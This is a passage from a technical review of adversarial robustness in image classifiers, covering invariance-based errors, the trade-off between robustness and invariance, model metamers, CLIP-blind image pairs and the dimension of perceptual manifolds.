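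In all these tests, the two errors affected different pairs of pictures. A forced collision can combine them in one picture. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) describes an attacker who alters a forbidden picture so that its code exactly matches that of a harmless one. If the alteration is too small to notice, the function is too sensitive to it and also makes the altered picture collide with the harmless one. This is like the example of the dog and the cat, but here the function's whole output matches, not just a label shared by thousands of pictures.

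Forced collisions for NeuralHash appeared soon after researchers extracted the network from Apple's operating system in August 2021. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite later work that produced them with imperceptible changes. Apple responded that a second, independent network on its servers would check every match before a person reviewed it. The experiments with feature adversaries suggest that this would help, since a collision made for one network usually does not work on another. Roboflow cautioned that it was still unclear how hard it would be to fool both networks with one picture.

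## Does protection against small changes make a classifier too insensitive?

Like PhotoDNA's threshold, the norm bound ε used in adversarial training trades one kind of error against another. If ε is too small, harmless changes just outside it can still change the network's answer. If ε is too large, some changes inside it turn the picture into something else, and the network learns to ignore them. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of ε prevents both errors.

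An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), starts from the extreme case of a classifier that gives every picture the same label. This classifier has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, because nothing can change its output, but it also misses every change of class. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of the class changes a network misses.

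### When pixel distance and people disagree

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if every image with the same true label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Pixel distances don't reliably separate changes that alter the object in an image from changes that don't. In an example from the workshop paper, a nearly invisible change to a photograph of a tennis ball has an l2 size of 24.3, while a change that replaces the ball with a strawberry has an l2 size of 23.2.

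The argument for a trade-off uses the smallest change that gives an image a new label:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which x + Δ belongs to a recognisable class other than O(x)

Suppose the strawberry is the nearest such image, so that ε* is 23.2 for this photograph. A network robust only up to 23 may misclassify the photograph after the nearly invisible change at 24.3, but a network robust up to 24 must give the strawberry the same label as the tennis ball.

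A bound that is too large makes an error certain, while one that is too small only makes an error possible, because the network may still classify the harmless change correctly. Robustness within a fixed pixel bound therefore cannot guarantee protection against both failures. The argument does not rule out a network that avoids both, as a perfect classifier would.

The conflict arises because the bound measures something different from what people see, not because of the arithmetic of a layer. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a linear layer's sensitivity depends on its largest singular value, the most it can stretch a change, while its insensitivity depends on its smallest singular value and its null space. For matrices in general, the largest singular value can change while the smallest singular value and the null space stay the same, and vice versa.

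Using a single bound for all images makes this problem worse, because ε* varies between images. The workshop paper reports that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) links whether an attack within a given bound can change an image's label to the image's contrast.

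Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, the obvious remedy, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier could store one correctly labelled image per class (ten images for the ten digits) and give each new image the label of the closest stored image. It would never make a mistake, because the closest stored image would always be from the right class. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels. This result does not rule out an approximate distance that works better than one based on pixels.

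### Digits that change class within the bound

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST because it was the only image task where networks could withstand large changes. Their attack doesn't use a network. It rotates training images by up to 20 degrees and shifts, shears or resizes them, then finds the closest match to a given digit, say an 8, among the images of other digits. It then changes the 8 to resemble that match.

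They used two norms. For the l0 norm, which counts the pixels that change, the attack sorts the differing pixels into clusters and looks for a few that are enough to make a new digit. For the l-infinity norm, it moves every pixel towards the other digit as far as the bound allows. They made 100 images for the l0 norm and 100 for each of two l-infinity bounds, 0.3 and 0.4.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The attack changed people's labels for 55% of the l0 images, 21% of the l-infinity images at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Successful l0 attacks changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand and succeeded with 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so the automated search misses many possible label changes.

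The l0 results do not quite fit the study's criterion of 70% agreement on a new label. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107. In the workshop paper, 48 images met the 70% criterion for the l0 norm and 14 met it for the 0.3 bound, but the success rates are listed as 55% and 21%. These rates probably count every image whose most common label was new.

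The next table covers only the images that people labelled differently after they were altered. It compares how often each network gives the new label with its accuracy under ordinary attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues give in an appendix. ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", is a defence that classifies a digit by modelling how each class looks. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white.

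| Network | Accuracy under l0 attack | Agreement with people, l0 | Accuracy under l-infinity attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Defence designed for l0 | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

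The undefended network agreed with people most often in both cases, and also at a bound of 0.4, where it agreed 51% of the time and the others 8 to 27%. But the samples are small. The percentages for 0.3 match a total of 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. Agreement also doesn't fall steadily as robustness rises. Binary-ABS withstood l0 attacks best, yet it agreed with people more often than two less robust networks did.

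The choice of undefended network also affects the comparison. In the workshop paper, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the l0 images and none of the l-infinity images, no better than several of the defended networks. The five defended networks have the same l0 figures in both papers, so the clear advantage of the later paper's undefended network, a ResNet-18, comes from that network's different result.

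Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem with a better-controlled experiment. They trained one network design with l-infinity bounds from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the bound rose. Training also made the network insensitive to changes larger than those it was protected against. When trained at 0.2, it got only 6% of digits right under attack at 0.3, yet it was also worse than an undefended network at noticing when changes of 0.3 or more altered the correct label. These results concern labels, but Engstrom and colleagues found an opposite effect on internal features. Different-looking images with nearly the same features are harder to find in robust networks.

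### A proof that guarantees the wrong answer

One of the networks was mathematically certified to keep the correct test label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within an l-infinity bound of 0.4. Across all 100 automatically generated images at that bound, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's on 12%.

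A classifier that never changed its answer would get these same scores, 63% on the automated images and 12% on the handmade ones, because people changed their label for 37% and 88% of them. The proof correctly guarantees that the network's answer will match the original label, but that label may be wrong for the altered image. If someone can turn a certified 3 into a 5 within the bound, the network will still answer "3".

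### Why overly robust networks score well on ordinary tests

MNIST makes such networks possible because almost all its pixels are close to black or white. In an example from the workshop paper, a classifier first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding hardly affects ordinary digits, and it removes any change that leaves a pixel on the same side of 0.5. But someone can add strokes in a grey just below 0.5 to a picture of the digit 1, so that a person sees a 4. Rounding deletes the strokes and makes the two pictures identical before the network processes them, so the step that protects the classifier also causes an exact feature collision.

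Tramèr and colleagues explain the wider pattern by "overly-robust features". These predict the label in the data set and survive changes large enough to alter the true label. They mirror the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which predict the label but do not survive even small changes. A small model contains both kinds. A hidden value z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are:

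- x₁ = z/2. Its sign is the true label.
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2}, which are noisy numbers with average z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ has the right sign only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. People leave odd cases out of the data sets they collect, so the model represents those data sets with a k just above 1. At k = 1.1, x₂ has the right sign 95.5% of the time.

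Now suppose an attacker may change every input by up to 0.99. The attacker can't reverse the sign of x₂, because x₂ is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps 95.5% accuracy on the tidy data under attack, if the test assumes that the labels stay the same. But x₁ is only 0.5 from zero, so the attacker can reverse the true label without changing x₂, and can choose changes that make the classifier wrong every time.

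Ordinary training on the same data makes the classifier too sensitive to small changes instead. The data include a few wrong labels, so x₁ alone does not fit them perfectly. The most accurate classifier also uses the many faint inputs, and changes proportional to 1/√d are enough to overturn its answer. Which failure appears therefore depends on what the training rewards. On MNIST, one overly robust pattern may be the number of bright pixels. It is fairly good at picking out 8s and still works when pixel values change by 0.4, but it is weak evidence that a shape is an 8 in general.

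A possible remedy in this model is to vary x₂ and the faint inputs at random during training so that only x₁ still predicts the label. The team tried a version of this on MNIST by letting the attacker rotate and shift each digit before adding noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

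### How far the trade-off applies to photographs

Networks for photographs withstand much smaller changes than networks for MNIST. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robustness, with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. These were the leading models in July 2026:

| Images and l-infinity bound | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary classifier |
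|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Some of the gap in the last two columns comes from differences in network design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This loss is a separate drawback and does not measure invariance-based errors, because a network that gives up fragile but predictive patterns can lose accuracy without missing anything a person would see.

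The trade-off matters at these bounds only if changes this small can alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to find changes of limited l2 size that would move a photograph into another class. They then showed each altered photograph for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, who chose among nine animal categories.

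When images were changed by an l2 size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. When the change aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Random noise of size 30 leaves people's answers mostly unchanged, and changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. So changes of equal size can be harmless or can alter the category people see, which is the misalignment that the trade-off requires.

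These changes are still larger than those that robust ImageNet networks are trained to ignore. An l2 size of 30 corresponds to changing each pixel value by about 20 of its 255 steps, while the usual ImageNet bound allows 4 steps, or an l2 size of at most 6.1. The study shows that much larger bounds would be unsafe for photographs, but it doesn't show that the current bound is unsafe.

CIFAR-10 images are smaller and their usual bound is twice as large, so the problem could arise sooner with them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that bigger networks and more data would raise this accuracy to at most about 90%. Reaching human performance this way would take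 about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips.

To understand the ceiling, three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network had misclassified. They judged 727 of these "invalid" because too few labellers could still recognise the original class. The three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the untouched versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

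In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. The benchmark counts these answers as failures, even though they match what most people saw. To get a perfect score, the network would have to keep the original label when most people see a different object, which is an invariance-based error. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear new class. So the benchmark clearly rewards this error on roughly 3% of the 10,000 test images, at least for attacks on this network.

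Three raters from the research team are a weak substitute for an oracle, and the study was not designed to find invariance-based errors. Those would be among the 7,371 images where the network kept the original label, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would keep it too. AutoAttack also searches for changes that alter the network's label, not for ones that alter only a person's. The results show that people's labels can change within the standard CIFAR-10 bound, but not how often robust networks keep the original label when that happens.

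### Are more robust networks closer to people?

Classifiers with better robustness scores could still agree better with people on images outside the bound. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with 1,008 artificial images. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet networks classified differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image.

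The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. The average over the four has to be about 50%, because the two networks behind each image always disagree and any answer matches exactly one of them. The rates are therefore useful only for comparing the networks, and none of the four did much better than the others.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near natural images and does not directly constrain them further away. The experiment did not include ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial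 training made agreement better or worse, but it gives no sign that raising robustness scores further will improve agreement.

### Training on both kinds of change

Addepalli and colleagues tried to make CIFAR-10 networks robust to changes of up to 16/255. At that size, some attacked images keep their class and others begin to look like a different one, but standard adversarial training gives all of them the original label. In their example, a frog looks partly like a deer after the attack but keeps the label "frog". Raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 81.1% to 64.9% and raised accuracy under attack at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%.

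They attribute the fall to conflicting labels, but that may not be the whole cause. With TRADES, another standard training method, the larger bound also reduced accuracy under attack at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. Conflicting labels do not obviously explain why training on large changes would make a network worse at resisting them, so the training itself may also have worked poorly.

Their alternative, "oracle-aligned adversarial training", uses the usual method for changes up to 12/255. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

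- For changes that may alter the class, the network learns to match a mixture of two outputs, α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ). Here f(x) is its output for the original image, and δ is an attack with a bound at least as large as the maximum used in training. The frog that resembles a deer can therefore get a partly "deer" answer.
- For changes that should keep the class, the attack has to keep the LPIPS distance to the original small, and the network learns to give the same output as before.

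LPIPS serves here as an approximation of the aligned distance, which would be very hard to build exactly. LPIPS could not separate the two kinds of change when computed with a standard AlexNet, but it could when computed with an adversarially trained network. The method outperformed earlier defences at perturbation limits of both 16/255 and 8/255.

During training, the method labels attacked images with the network's own predictions instead of human labels. It relies on the tendency of attacks on robust networks to produce pictures that resemble the new class. If the network's prediction already fails to reflect a change that people notice, the method cannot correct this. Addepalli and colleagues list sensitivity to real changes of class among their ideal goals, but they did not evaluate it because human labels are hard to obtain. Their results show better resistance to attack but do not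 measure the effect on invariance-based errors.

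## Do people and networks agree on which images are the same?

Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see, so some researchers take images that a network treats as the same and ask whether people do too. The idea comes from the study of colour vision. The human eye measures colour with only three types of sensor, each of which adds up the light over a range of wavelengths. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths therefore look identical if they produce the same three totals. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to match the yellow of a lamp that emits only yellow light. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. As Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) recount in *MAME*, these pairs showed that people do not sense wavelengths directly.

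Model metamers are the network equivalent of human metamers. Each is a synthetic image with nearly the same features as a natural image at a chosen layer, so it is a kind of feature collision. Metameric sampling produced similar pairs by running a network backwards, but nobody asked a panel of people what the resulting images showed.

### What people see in a network's metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started each metamer from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce

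‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of features for the natural image and A′ is the list for the metamer. They kept a metamer only if its features matched far better than those of random pairs of training images, on three different measures, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

Participants only had to name the object in each image, not judge whether the two images were identical. A test of sameness would be too strict, because a person can notice a difference using any part of the visual system, while the network has learned only one task. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose among 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people got 89% of unaltered photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well.

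The team made metamers from 400 photographs for each of ten networks with standard training. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them, but they recognised fewer from later layers. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise. People's accuracy on these layers was close to chance, and their wrong answers had no detectable pattern.

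Four networks trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, gave similar results. Reliance on texture is not enough to explain these results, because training on pictures with misleading textures did not make the metamers easier to recognise. The researchers also found the same decline with sounds, in two networks that recognise spoken words.

These metamers clearly show insensitivity, but most are not invariance-based adversarial examples, because, like the noise-covered photographs from the null-space search, they don't belong to another recognisable class.

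Other networks also failed to recognise most late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50. Other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people did, across all the networks and layers that generated them. The collisions therefore come largely from the peculiarities of individual networks. If they came from ignoring differences that don't matter for the task, other networks trained on the same task should ignore those differences too.

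### A partial gain from adversarial training

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every image network tested and in all but one of the audio networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Even with adversarial training, late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than photographs. The test is also fairly easy, since people may still be able to pick the right one of 16 categories when a picture is badly distorted.

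More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet show the difference more clearly. LowpassAlexNet smooths its features before reducing their resolution, while VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two resisted attacks about equally well, and both did better than ordinary AlexNet against attacks and feature adversaries. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly those from the intermediate layers.

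Feather and colleagues explain this by comparing sets of images. A network is robust around a photograph if it gives the same label to every image that people cannot tell from that photograph. It passes the metamer test if people give the same label to every image that the network cannot tell from the photograph. A network can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Different features, same label

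Engstrom and colleagues had earlier adjusted one photograph until its features at the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 matched those of another. The adjusted image still looked like the first photograph when the network was ordinary, but came to look like the second when the network had been adversarially trained, whichever photograph the search started from. The adversarially trained network gave the same result when the second image came from a class it had never seen or was a structured random pattern. The evidence consists of sample pictures that were not judged by a panel of people, but the experiment by Feather and colleagues also found that adversarial training brings an improvement, though an incomplete one.

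This seems to conflict with the bounded trade-off, in which robust classifiers keep their answer after a digit has turned into another digit. If a robust network's features change with a picture's content, we might expect its answer to change too.

The two results are compatible because many different sets of features lead to the same label. Suppose a digit classifier computes two features, b for the share of bright pixels and c for closed loops, and outputs "8" when 10b + c − 4 is positive and "3" otherwise. A typical 8 has b = 0.35 and c = 1 and scores +0.5. A typical 3 has b = 0.2 and c = 0 and scores −2. Closing the loops of the 3 with a few thin strokes raises b to 0.23 and c to 1. A person now sees an 8, but the score is −0.7, so the classifier still outputs "3". This is an invariance-based error without a feature collision, because the features have clearly changed while the label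 has not.

The invertible network also kept information that it didn't use for its prediction, and *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) argues that adversarially trained networks do the same.

The size of the allowed change explains less of the difference between the two findings than the contrast between features and labels does. Engstrom and colleagues ran their main search without a limit, while Tramèr and colleagues worked within a norm bound. But Engstrom and colleagues also repeated their search within a bound. They could closely match another photograph's features in the ordinary network without moving far from the starting image, but in the robust network they needed a bound much larger than the one used in training. Feature collisions are therefore harder to find in robust networks with or without a limit. The two teams used different networks,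 images and training bounds, so this comparison shows only that their findings can both be true. A stronger test would measure both kinds of error in the same network.

### Searches that stretch the image

Besides generating metamers, researchers can explore what a network ignores by searching for images that differ from a reference but keep one output unit active. Tausani and colleagues pushed either an image's pixels or its features at a middle or deep layer away from the reference. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. An image generator turns 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the algorithm tries 50 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, using the best 30% from each round to guide the next.

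In a robust ResNet50, pushing the pixels away mainly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing middle-layer features away changed texture and colour, and pushing deep features away changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. This last kind of change is often harmless, since a cup is still a cup when seen from another side.

Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories after seeing each for 50 milliseconds. Overall, they recognised the robust network's images more easily than the ordinary network's. This advantage of adversarial training shrank with depth, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise when the push applied to deeper layers, while the ordinary network's deep-layer images were its easiest. The robust network had been trained against changes limited in l2 distance. When the images came from a network trained with an l-infinity bound, other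 robust networks recognised them equally well or better at deeper layers, but that test did not include people.

The team also used Feather and colleagues' code to make metamers from the same 120 photographs, and tested six ordinary and six robust networks on both kinds of image. Guessing would give an accuracy of 8.3%.

| Source network and layer | Metamers, ordinary observers | Metamers, robust observers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, ordinary observers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust observers |
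|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, middle | 93.9% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary, late | 31.0% | 12.1% | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| Robust, middle | 99.7% | 98.5% | 72.2% | 85.7% |
| Robust, late | 99.4% | 99.0% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

For the ordinary network, the two methods give opposite trends because they hold different things constant. A metamer must match every feature at the chosen layer, while a Stretch-and-Squeeze image must differ as much as possible at that layer and preserve only the response of one output unit. Late-layer metamers therefore show what the early layers discard, and stretching the late layer shows which differences reach that layer but are lost just before the output.

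### Metamers for several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers reflect the peculiarities of one network, a metamer for several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search spent ten steps on matching one network's features before moving to the next, and cycled through the group for 40,000 steps. They used a group of four convolutional networks, a group of four vision transformers, and adversarially trained versions of both groups.

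About 25 networks outside each group then classified the resulting images into 16 categories. Average accuracy on late-layer metamers was 42%, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments. Accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Groups of convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, but groups of ordinary transformers did not. The robust transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified.

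This supports the idea that individual peculiarities cause much of the problem. Lukas and colleagues also describe the convolutional metamers as closer to human vision, but they tested recognition only with other networks and automatic measures of image quality. Feather and colleagues found that recognition by networks predicts recognition by people, so networks are a reasonable proxy for people, though nobody has checked this on these images.

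In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) compared 80 networks from 15 families. They fitted each network to predict brain-scan responses to photographs, separately for two visual areas in each of eight people, which gave 1,280 models. They then made 9,000 images, each designed to leave the predictions of one whole family unchanged, and tested them on all the other families.

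The error is 0 if an image leaves the predicted brain response unchanged, and 1 if it changes the response as much as swapping one photograph for another typically does. The average error was 0.087 within the family used to make the image and 0.413 in other families, so families share some, but far from all, of their insensitivity.

Images made with VGG networks worked fairly well on other families, but images from other families worked less well on VGG. MobileNet showed the reverse. One possible reason is that VGG discards less information, so an image that matches on VGG tends to match on the others too. Ono and colleagues caution that part of the pattern may come from the search. The families contained between one and fifteen networks, and every search stopped after 800 steps, however difficult the match was. They also measured predicted brain responses and did not test whether people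 recognised the images.

### A flaw of the network or of the search?

If two images have the same features, the network cannot tell them apart, however they were found. A metamer that people cannot recognise is therefore evidence about the network, provided the search succeeded in matching the features. But a search finds only some of the possible metamers. The original photograph and images very close to it also have the right features, but a search that starts from noise is unlikely to reach them. By contrast, the image generator of Teterwak and colleagues found natural-looking pictures that roughly matched a network's logits.

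Feather and colleagues checked whether the search itself could have produced their result. Recognition stayed poor when they changed the optimisation method, and differences in how closely the features matched did not predict which metamers people recognised. A penalty on rough, noisy patterns made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, and it made the features match less closely. They accept that the search doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly, which could exaggerate or hide differences between networks.

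The replication by Tausani and colleagues gives a further reason for caution. In the late layer of the robust ResNet50, metamers were 8 units from their reference photographs, while two photographs of the same category were 239 apart. In the ordinary network, these distances were 357 and 385. The ordinary network's metamers were thus almost as far from their references as other photographs of the same category, and can hardly count as collisions. Tausani and colleagues state that metamers are much closer to their references than natural images are to each other, but their figures for this layer of the ordinary network do not support that.

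This does not overturn the original experiment. Feather and colleagues report correlations close to 1 between the matched features, and they discarded metamers that failed their checks. They also used only layers where a network's parallel paths had rejoined. The replication's late layer, by contrast, has 25,088 units, which places it inside a block that a shortcut connection bypasses. But failed searches probably explain part of the replication's gap between ordinary and robust networks. Any claim that one network has worse metamers than another needs figures for how well each search succeeded.

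A different objection is that people may have strange metamers of their own. Nobody can compute them, because that would require access to a brain's internal responses. Kamao and colleagues instead measured human metamers from people's answers. Their program alters a photograph in several directions, a person judges whether the result still matches the original, and the program uses the answer to choose the next image. The directions came from texture-like summaries of features at three layers of a robust ResNet50. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the early layer than from the late ones, which the researchers interpret as weaker agreement between people and the network in early processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest disagreement in late layers, but they tested whether people could name the object, while Kamao and colleagues tested whether people could see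 any difference. Feather and colleagues also argue that odd metamers are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, since changes to training and design made them less common.

### Photographs that an encoder barely separates

Metamers are artificial, and most late-layer ones look nothing like a photograph. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) reports a search among ordinary pictures for near-collisions in CLIP, a type of network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP is the image encoder in many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The encoder turns a picture into features, and a language model uses these to write an answer.

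The researchers compared pictures from two large collections using CLIP and DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two images' feature vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A "CLIP-blind pair" had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP (an angle of less than 18 degrees) but below 0.6 in DINOv2 (more than 53 degrees).

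They built a test called MMVP from such pairs, with 150 pairs and 300 questions about visible details, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model scored on a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would give 25%. Of the vision-language models they tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points below people. Those scores do not indicate how the models of 2026 would do.

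The pairs show that an encoder can give nearly the same features to two unaltered photographs that people easily tell apart. They do not measure how often this happens, because the researchers searched for extreme cases and then wrote questions about the details CLIP had missed.

A wrong answer could come from the encoder or the language model, but several results pointed to the encoder. The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, including direction, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP-type encoders on their own by having them match pictures with short descriptions. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models built on CLIP, the question types that were hard for the encoder also tended to be hard for the whole model, with correlations above 0.7. However, nine types is a small sample, and some types may be hard for both the encoder and the language model. Larger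 encoders did not solve the problem. The best of ten encoders matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly, and one with five billion parameters matched 33.3%. Size and training data clearly helped with only two of the nine types, colour and the state of an object.

Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. The team retrained LLaVA with mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 features. As the share of DINOv2 features rose, the model got worse at following instructions, but its answers about visual details improved until the share reached about 75%. Supplying both sets of features side by side improved the answers about details without making the model worse at following instructions. The encoder was therefore responsible for at least part of the failure. The language model's ability to use the features also matters, since changing the mixture affected how well it followed instructions.

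An exact collision would settle the question, because no language model could recover a difference absent from its input. A CLIP-blind pair is only a near-collision. If both lists of features are scaled to length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.95 still leaves them 0.32 apart, and a later layer could learn to amplify that difference. In a model such as LLaVA, the language model also works with separate features for different parts of the picture, so it isn't limited to CLIP's overall list. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output could help locate the error. If it can tell which way the dog faces but the full model cannot, the encoder has kept the information and the error comes from how the rest of the model uses it.

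## Do adversarial examples arise because a network accepts too many images as one class?

A network that confidently gives unlike pictures the same label accepts more images into a class, such as "cat", than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the images that a network accepts as cats spread through nearly the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to some of them, and an attacker only needs to find one.

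They call the set of accepted images the network's perceptual manifold for a class c:

PM = {x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. The network confidently assigns every image in this set to class c, but the images need not share any features.

### Estimating the dimension of the set

Nobody can list all these images, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled them by searching. Each search starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the probability of the class, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. It stops once the probability passes 0.9. The researchers then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways.

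The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If all the variances are equal, the ratio is D. If there are two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because the samples vary mostly along one line.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a set of d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−d), so its median is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.001 in 500. When d is large, the method needs far more samples than anyone can collect, and it gives only a lower bound on d.

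| Network and measure | Network's set | Photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, participation ratio | about 3,060 of 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, participation ratio | over 130,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |
| CLIP, participation ratio | over 135,000 of 150,528 | about 20 |

The paper's main illustration compares 3,060 dimensions with about 20 for CIFAR-10, but the two numbers come from different measures. The gap is still very large on either measure alone.

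For CLIP, the set contains images whose features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with those of a caption, such as "a photo of a bedroom". Using a meaningless string of letters as the caption gave a set of about the same dimension. Real photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with simple captions, so the set leaves out the photographs that the caption describes.

### How high dimension can bring a set close

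In a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a flat set can run right across the cube in d directions and have a fixed, random position in the other D − d. A random point in the cube differs from the nearest point of the set only in those D − d directions. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so the average squared distance from the point to the set is (D − d)/6. In three dimensions, that is 2/6 for a line and 1/6 for a sheet.

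A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a random point is typically about 22.6 from a 20-dimensional set, which is about as far as it is from another random point. It is only about 1.4 from a 3,060-dimensional set. The usual attack bound of 8/255 on each number allows an l2 change of up to 1.7.

A flat set that crosses the whole cube is a special case. Salvatore and colleagues used filled ellipsoids, which have a limited size, and derived

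average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

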